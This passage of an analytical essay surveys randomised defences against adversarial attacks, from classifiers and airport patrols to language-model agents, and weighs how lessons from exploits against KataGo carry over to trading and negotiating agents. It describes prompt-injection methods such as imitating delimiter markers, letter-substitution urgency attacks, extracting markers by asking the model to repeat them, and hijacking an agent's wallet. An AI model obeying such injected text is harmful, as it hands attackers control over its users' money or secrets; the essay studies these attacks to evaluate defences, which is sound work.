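Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated the contest between attacker and classifier as a zero-sum game. The attacker can change an image in infinitely many ways, so von Neumann's minimax theorem doesn't apply directly. The researchers assumed a small penalty for each attack, which gives the attacker a reason to leave an image alone when no attack would work. Under this assumption, they proved that no fixed classifier is best against every attack, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

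This is because neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The best attack moves images just across the classifier's boundary between two categories. The defender's best reply is to move the boundary, and the attacker then needs a different attack.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two classifiers and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The mixture classified 55% of the images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier with adversarial training.

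A better attack removed that improvement. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, pointed out that the usual test looks for a change to the image that does well against the average of the two models. If one model fails when the image shifts in one direction and the other fails when it shifts in another, a compromise between the two shifts may fool neither model. Their attack targeted the models one at a time. In one comparison, it cut the mixture's accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the single model's 45.7%, so the defender's best choice was to use the single model every time.

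Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three models whose weaknesses seemed very different. Each model classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but none when it was the target. If every attack could fool only one model, a model chosen at random would be right about 58% of the time. Under the new attack, it was right 14.9% of the time, so the attack must often have found changes that fooled at least two models at once. An operator who attacks each model separately can therefore wrongly conclude that their weaknesses don't overlap.

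### The exact condition for two models

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each model. Let d be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. The random choice beats the better model only if

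d > |e₁ − e₂|

The best odds are then even, and the attacker succeeds on a share of (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2.

For example, suppose an attacker can fool one model on 45% of images and the other on 50%. If d is 15%, an even draw lowers the attacker's success rate to 40%. If d is 5% or less, the operator should just use the better model. However different the weaknesses are, the rate can't fall below 25%, half the rate for the weaker model. (The odds are even here, and not 0.375, because every mistake costs the same.)

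The condition explains why the earlier mixture failed. Its second model had learned only to handle attacks on the first, and an attacker could fool the second model on every image. The gap between the two models was so large that no random choice between them could help.

A fixed classifier might do as well as a random one. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) showed that when there are only two categories, some fixed classifier does at least as well as any given random one. The operator may not already have that classifier, though, so someone would have to build it. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies problems with more than two categories, where randomising can matter.

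### How much of the protection is random

Randomised defences can seem strong because testers find them hard to attack. One defence resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers considered it computationally impossible for an attack to account for every possible position. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how other researchers bypassed the defence by searching for changes to the image that worked across the random positions.

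In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether such defences need randomness. They took three defences that add random noise to an image before classifying it, and made versions that reused the same noise every time.

One of the three defences classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its fixed version was just as hard to attack once it used about five copies, compared with 100 in the original design. The fixed version of another defence also performed almost identically to the original. The third defence adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its fixed version did worse, classifying 67% of images correctly under attack, compared with 88% for the random version. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the random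 version.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can. The third defence supports that advice less strongly than the other two, since using a single fixed pattern lost about a quarter of the protection. But a few known patterns were enough to recover it, so the defence didn't need a new random pattern for every image.

They also named the danger of repeated attempts the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Suppose a randomised defence misses each malicious image 1% of the time. An attacker who submits the same image 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A fixed defence with the same average error rate always lets through the same 1% of malicious images, so resubmitting a blocked one doesn't help.

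The attacker could try 100 different images instead. If the defence's mistakes on them are independent, the chance of finding one that works is again 63%, and that image will work every time. A random defence is therefore worse when the attacker needs only one success, such as a single large payment. It can be better when the attacker needs the same attack to work repeatedly, because no image gets through reliably.

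Randomness can also slow the search, because attackers can't tell from one result whether a change helped or they just got lucky. They can address this by repeating each test. In a simulation in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), attackers who discarded results that varied between repeats raised their success rate by 16.7%. The extra tests had little downside for them unless the operator charged for each one or noticed the repetition.

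### Patrols, currency trades and large orders

Random schedules suit airport security better, because attackers usually lose something when an attack fails. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use a program called ARMOR to choose times and places for road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR solves what researchers call a security game, in which the police choose the odds of guarding each place and an attacker watches long enough to learn those odds before picking a target. Places where an attack would do more harm get more patrols, but the schedules don't repeat in a way that an observer could use.

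An attacker may watch for weeks without learning where tomorrow's patrol will be, and anyone the police catch is unlikely to get a second try. But attacks on airports are too rare to show whether one schedule is better than another, so the case for the program depends mostly on calculations and simulations.

The same approach can place decoys, called honeypots, on a computer network. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) uses a language model to predict the best probabilities for placing a limited number of honeypots at different points of a network whose connections keep changing. Because the model supplies probabilities, it doesn't have to behave randomly itself.

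Some currency exchanges use random delays to make speed less valuable. A very fast trader can see a price change elsewhere and buy at an exchange's old price before slower traders update their offers. ParFX, a currency exchange that opened in 2013, responded by holding every order for a random 20 to 80 milliseconds. If two traders' delays are independent and every delay in that range is equally likely, the order of a trader who is one millisecond faster is processed first only about 52% of the time, instead of always.

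Repeated attempts could defeat this defence too. If each order gets its own random delay, a trader who sends ten copies of an order while a rival sends one has a 91% chance of being first, even without a head start. An exchange can prevent this by giving all of a trader's orders the same delay, or by charging for orders that the trader cancels. The 91% figure is calculated from the delay rule and doesn't measure how much money slower traders save.

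Investors also randomise large purchases. A fund that wants a million shares usually splits the order into small pieces, because one large order would drive up the price. If its program bought 1,000 shares every minute, another program could detect the pattern and buy just before each piece, much as the sandwich bots did on Ethereum. Many trading programs therefore vary the size and timing of the pieces. This hides when the next piece will arrive, but other programs can still detect that someone keeps buying. The fund can't easily tell how much money randomising saved, since it can't place the same order twice under the same conditions.

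### Random prompts

The prompt is the simplest thing to randomise in a language-model agent. Developers often mark where outside text begins and ends, and tell the model to ignore any instructions between the markers. An attacker who knows the closing marker can imitate it, so that the text after it seems to come from the developer.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, made the markers unpredictable. For each request, their program randomly picked a pair from 84 that had done well in earlier tests. They tried 1,200 attack texts five times each on an agent that summarised documents. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8% on Llama 3.3. The defence added less than a tenth of a millisecond to each request.

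Their formula for an attacker who knows the whole list shows how much of this depends on the random choice. With n pairs, the attacker guesses the right one with probability 1/n and gets through. A wrong guess still works with some probability q, because the model may obey the text anyway:

probability of success = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q

With 100 pairs and q at 5%, the attacker succeeds 5.95% of the time. An unlimited list would only reduce this to 5%, so a developer gains more by lowering q than by adding pairs. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same list of markers, attacks succeeded between 21% and 95% of the time, depending on how the prompt explained the markers.

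A success rate of 5.95% is also high for an attacker who can retry. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang and colleagues left attacks that adapt to the defence for later work.

The original list of markers is public, and an attacker who learns a leaked marker can use it whenever the program picks it again. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generated a new pair of markers for every request. They tested this defence against a newer attack that replaces some letters with digits and stresses urgency. On Llama 3.3, the attack succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts with the original list and 38 of 100 with new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

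The large drop on Llama may have come from the form of the new markers, which looked different from those on the list. Unpredictability probably doesn't explain it, because the attack used the same text every time and doesn't seem to have relied on guessing a marker.

Making a new marker for each request helped most clearly against leaks. One attack asked the model to repeat its markers, and the model did so every time under both systems. A marker stolen from the list could still help an attacker later, but one made for a single request was already useless.

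### Rotating language models

Other designs vary the model instead of the prompt, which security researchers call moving target defence. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (2023) describes a system that collects answers from eight language models and picks at random among those that seem helpful and harmless. It reports that the success rate of jailbreaks fell from as high as 37.5% to zero. Some or all of that improvement may have come from checking the answers, which would help even without a random choice.

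*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) keeps one model and varies the settings that control how it chooses words. This is easier for a company that rents a model and can't change its internals, but the versions all have the same training, so they probably share many weaknesses.

*SmoothLLM* makes several copies of a user's prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks to below 1% on several models. The defence works because jailbreak strings found by a computer search often fail if a few characters change. A false story about a rival supplier would still make sense with a few typing errors, so *SmoothLLM* is unlikely to stop it.

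As of late 2026, there seem to be no published results for randomised prompts or rotating language models against an attacker that adapts to them. Tests of other defences suggest that adaptation makes a difference. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that rewrites its prompt injections after learning whether they worked. Against many of the defences, this attacker succeeded far more often than the fixed attacks in standard tests.

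*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that kept adjusting its approach for hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary software that checked each response before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested separately with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret. Rotating among these three would probably not have protected the secrets for long, even if each attack worked on only one of them, because the attacker could have repeated an attack until the vulnerable model came up.

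An operator with two different models could also run both and require both to approve a request. In the example at the start of this section, exploit A fools only model 1 and exploit B fools only model 2, so neither would get a payment approved, but exploit C, which fools both, still would. Running both models costs more than choosing one at random, and honest requests fail when either model wrongly refuses. A company could choose a model at random for ordinary conversation and require both to approve large payments.

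### What the operator gives up

Rotation also gives some customers the worse model. Suppose 1% of sessions are attacks. At the odds in the first example, rotation saves 2.25 per attack, or 0.0225 per session. But the operator runs model 1 in 37.5% of all sessions, most of them with honest customers. If model 1 earns even 0.06 less than model 2 in an average session, that loss cancels the benefit. Rotation therefore makes sense only when the models are almost equally good at the job or attacks are common.

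Keeping several models ready can also be expensive, as *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The operator has to search each one for weaknesses, and search again whenever one changes.

Each search also takes longer if the system behaves randomly. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing it, and a tester who tries it 20 times still has a 36% chance. The operator may then release a system with a weakness that a patient attacker will find.

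Customers may also object to decisions that depend on which model was randomly chosen, since two people could make the same complaint and only one get a refund. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) recommends that a classifier used for critical decisions always give the same answer to the same input. It describes converting a random classifier into a fixed one by fixing several random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. This makes decisions consistent but gives the attacker a fixed target again.

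If the operator keeps selecting models at random, it has to record which model and settings produced each decision so that it can explain the decision later. It must also keep those records secret for as long as they could help an attacker. Dorzhiev and Liu warn that anyone who can read the system's logs may be able to reconstruct the markers in its prompts.

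## How open competition differs from Go

Companies can block an opponent's account, charge the opponent for a failed trick or require a second model's approval for a move. A Go program can't do any of this, so companies' agents may be safer than KataGo. But they may also be more vulnerable, because their opponents can lie to them about the rules or give them orders, which KataGo's opponents couldn't do.

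### The argument over the Go results

Several of the Go researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and think their results are a warning about other kinds of AI. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out that many people expected odd weaknesses to disappear once AI systems became capable enough, but KataGo still had one. They name automated trading and critical infrastructure as settings where people would have reason to look for such weaknesses.

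Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*, expect defence to be even harder in more complicated settings. Go should be an easy case, as Tseng and colleagues explain, because KataGo plays far better than any person and its opponent has few legal moves to choose from. Go is also zero-sum, so in principle a program gives up nothing by becoming harder to exploit. A selling agent that becomes suspicious of strangers may turn away honest customers. (In practice, KataGo did get weaker after nine rounds of hardening.)

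The attacker's circumstances also matter. In an online discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a commenter, apparently the writer Gwern, noted that the researchers nearly gave up before their method worked, even though they could practise without limit against a fixed opponent. The commenter thought an AI system that regularly trained its own successors would be much harder to attack this way. But a company that rents out a fixed model might not notice someone searching for an exploit among billions of ordinary requests.

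A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* raised a different doubt. If you could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times before playing him, it would be debatable whether you had beaten him yourself. This is a fair point about skill, but it doesn't reduce the money a trader loses to a well-prepared opponent.

In the same discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation that would limit the result to certain programs. He suggested that KataGo counts the empty points around a group by passing partial counts from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the counts could keep circulating, so KataGo would count the same points repeatedly. Vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a better method would have done little to improve KataGo's results in training.

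Later experiments with a transformer showed that the convolutional network was not the only cause. Rings were also rare in training, and other agents could be vulnerable to situations they have rarely seen. For example, a language model has probably seen few buyers who describe a low offer as a rescue boat. Wu later told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

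### Practising on the target

The Go exploiter played about a million games against frozen versions of KataGo. Many real systems don't give an attacker that kind of practice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filtered spam through four layers of defence. The first looked for automated activity, so attackers couldn't send thousands of test posts in a short time. The other three checked the account, its behaviour and finally the content.

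An attacker whose post disappeared usually couldn't tell which layer had caught it, and the same post could get different responses at different times. An exploiter that learns from wins and losses would struggle with results this unclear. Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a company's internet traffic, are also hard to practise on. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that their makers don't design them for outsiders to query.

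*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that researchers often assume more access than attackers usually have in practice, although every kind of attack the study considered was possible somewhere.

Agents built on rented language models are much more exposed, because an attacker can rent the same model and practise on it. The test orders sent to the sandwich bots showed that trading bots can be exposed too.

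Updating a target agent protects it less if each version resembles the last. Each time KataGo's developer trained it against known attacks, researchers could adapt an older exploiter to the new version.

### Failed attempts

When the Go researchers lost a practice game, they lost only computing time, but the trader who pushed up the price of XRP would have lost about $43,000 if the push had failed. Real targets can also limit the number of attempts or detect a suspicious one, and some owners reportedly shut down their Polymarket bots before losing more.

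Limiting attempts doesn't necessarily stop a skilled attacker, though. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords, to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page:

| Place | Queries to the detectors | Time and people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| Second | 343 | Not reported |
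| Third | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably mostly automated |

The contest rewarded teams for using few queries, and the winners relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. The winners took a long time partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. A limit of 400 queries would have stopped the automated approach but not the top two teams. Query limits therefore increase the effort an attack takes, but part of that effort is expert time, which a count of queries doesn't measure.

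Avoiding notice can also be expensive. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common features, not finding an input that fools a detector.

### Reputation and the courts

KataGo's opponents faced no punishment for exploiting it. A dishonest trader can lose customers or go to prison, but only if someone can identify them. Grok's case is the best evidence that identification matters, because the thief reportedly offered to return most of the money only after the token's community had identified him.

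Reputation did little to restrain Inject+Voss in the negotiation tournament, where every deal was a one-off. In an open market, an exploiter with a bad reputation may open a new account.

The courts have been inconsistent, partly because markets have different rules. Coscia went to prison for spoofing on a futures market, while a judge acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers over trades on Ethereum, which had no such rules. Still, the brothers faced charges for two and a half years, which might deter others.

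### Refusing and reversing a deal

A Go player who stops playing loses the game, while a negotiator can walk away and keep its outside option. This should make a negotiator much harder to exploit, but it protects an agent only if the agent refuses bad deals or ordinary software refuses them on its behalf. All six models in the profit search accepted ultimatum deals so bad that they would have done better by refusing every offer.

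People can also reverse some deals or stop an agent before it does more damage. In Google's code repository, a human maintainer had to accept any malicious change. But agents can act faster than people can respond. Flashbots patched its relay within hours of learning of the Ethereum attack, but the bots' money was already gone, and nobody could simply cancel the trades. An owner who expects to step in needs a delay before large payments, or a way to reverse them.

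### False rules and hijacking

An opponent in Go has at most 362 choices per turn, one for each point on the board plus a pass. A negotiator with a vocabulary of 5,000 words could write 25 million two-word messages, though most would be nonsense. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Go already has too many positions for a defender to check them all. Nobody appears to have measured how much the extra choices help an attacker.

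A more important difference is probably that a negotiator can lie about the rules. Go software enforces the rules regardless of what either player believes, but the attacker in the ultimatum game could claim that the display had swapped the two players' shares.

Hijacking has no equivalent in Go. The thief who took the money from Grok's wallet didn't have to outbargain anyone, and even the best negotiating agent could lose its money this way.

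### Why real attackers often use simple tricks

With more kinds of attack to choose from, an attacker also may not need a sophisticated one. To see what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues examined web pages from July 2022 that a company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. There were 9,174 such pages, and two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that someone might have altered to evade the detector.

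The tricks were simple. Some pages blurred or cropped the logo, others changed the style of the company's name, and a few left out both the name and the logo. None of these tricks seemed to require gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. Many laboratory attacks use gradients to find the most effective change.

This evidence has a gap, because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. If a more sophisticated attack had fooled the detector completely, it would have confidently rated the page as safe, and the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues said when they presented the work in 2023 that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

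The title of the paper also doesn't rule out attacks like the one on KataGo, which worked without access to KataGo's gradients.

More recent evidence from the web also points to simple attacks. Google searched an archive of public web pages for prompt injections and found 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

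Google also saw few of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025, as *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) reports. But Google did not search social media, where the attack on Grok took place.

### Money and the number of targets

An attacker earns nothing by beating KataGo repeatedly, but might make money every time they use a working attack on a selling agent. The same attack may also work on other agents that use the same model. Still, there seems to be no public record of anyone using one such attack to steal from many companies' agents.

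In a market, a defence can also succeed by making an attack unprofitable, even if the attack is still possible. The Go researchers kept training exploiters, even though winning paid nothing, because they wanted to know whether they could beat each new defence. Attackers who want money have less reason to persist. After Polymarket changed how it settled its five-minute Bitcoin contract, most of the accounts that had profited from manipulation stopped trading it.

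### Not knowing the other side

KataGo also has no information about who its opponent is, but optimal play in Go doesn't require it. In a zero-sum game such as Go, optimal play guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. In a market, the right action often depends on who is on the other side. For example, the Polymarket bots' sales would have been good trades with an ordinary buyer.

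Bankrbot's mistake showed that knowing which account sent a message isn't always enough. A target that can't identify an exploiter also can't refuse to deal with it or take it to court.

### When both sides can lose

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the economics of security is not zero-sum, because the attacker's gain often differs from the defender's loss. This could make exploitation either more or less common.

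An exploiter may lose future trade with its target. In the ultimatum game, an even split gives each player a surplus of 20. An exploiter that takes 35 and never deals with the target again ends up with less than it would have made from two fair deals. But the attacker in the profit search took 65 from GPT-OSS-120B, so it would end up worse off only if the two could otherwise have made at least four fair deals. The target might also come back if its owner doesn't notice the loss, and the participants in Project Deal barely noticed when a weaker agent represented them.

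An attacker can also do harm without earning anything. The message that circulated among Microsoft's test agents cost their owners money, and nobody profited. A competitor or vandal might spread such a message deliberately, and the rule that an attack must pay for itself gives no protection against someone who only wants to cause damage.

### Which claims about Go carry over

| Difference from Go | Effect on exploitation | Strength of the evidence |
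|---|---|---|
| The attacker may have no frozen copy to practise on | Harder for hidden systems, but less so for agents on rented models | Moderate: Facebook's filter and tests on rented models |
| The target can limit or notice attempts | Harder | Moderate: skilled contest teams needed few queries |
| Failed attempts can cost money | Harder | Moderate: clear in the XRP trade, but not measured widely |
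| Reputation, contracts and courts can punish an attacker | Harder if someone can identify the attacker | Weak: few cases, with mixed results |
| The target can refuse a deal | Harder only if the agent or its software does refuse | Strong: six models accepted deals worse than none |
| People can intervene or reverse a deal | Harder if they have time | Moderate: a few real cases |
| The attacker has more possible moves | Probably easier | Weak: no direct comparison |
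| The attacker can lie about the rules | Easier | Strong in experiments |
| The attacker can hijack the agent | Easier | Strong: experiments and a real theft |
| One attack may work on many targets | Easier | Moderate: strong in tests, but no known mass theft |
| The attacker wants money | Easier to fund an attack, but easier to deter one | Moderate: Polymarket's rule change |
| The target may not know who it faces | Easier | Moderate: several real cases |
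| Most dealings are not zero-sum | Uncertain | Weak: depends on repeat business and motive |

The first claim from Go was that an agent far better than any human can still lose most of its games to an opponent trained against it. A weaker version holds in open competition, where an agent that does well against ordinary opponents can lose badly to one that has searched for its weaknesses. GPT-5.2 lost this way in the ultimatum game. The negotiation studies don't test the claim about superhuman agents, because they did not establish that their models bargain better than skilled people.

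The claim that an exploiter needs much less computing than its target applies only partly to open competition. It holds for attackers who can practise cheaply on a rented model. For others, computing may matter much less than expert time, money at risk and the chance of punishment. Many real attackers don't train anything, so the percentages from Go can't predict what they will spend.

The third claim, that an agent trained to resist known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, applies best to open competition. In CAISI's tests, an agent that resisted most known attacks failed against new ones designed for its model. However, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy. KataGo remained vulnerable because the researchers could keep looking for new attacks at no risk. In a market, a quick repair may be enough if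 it comes before the attacker has recovered the cost of finding the attack.
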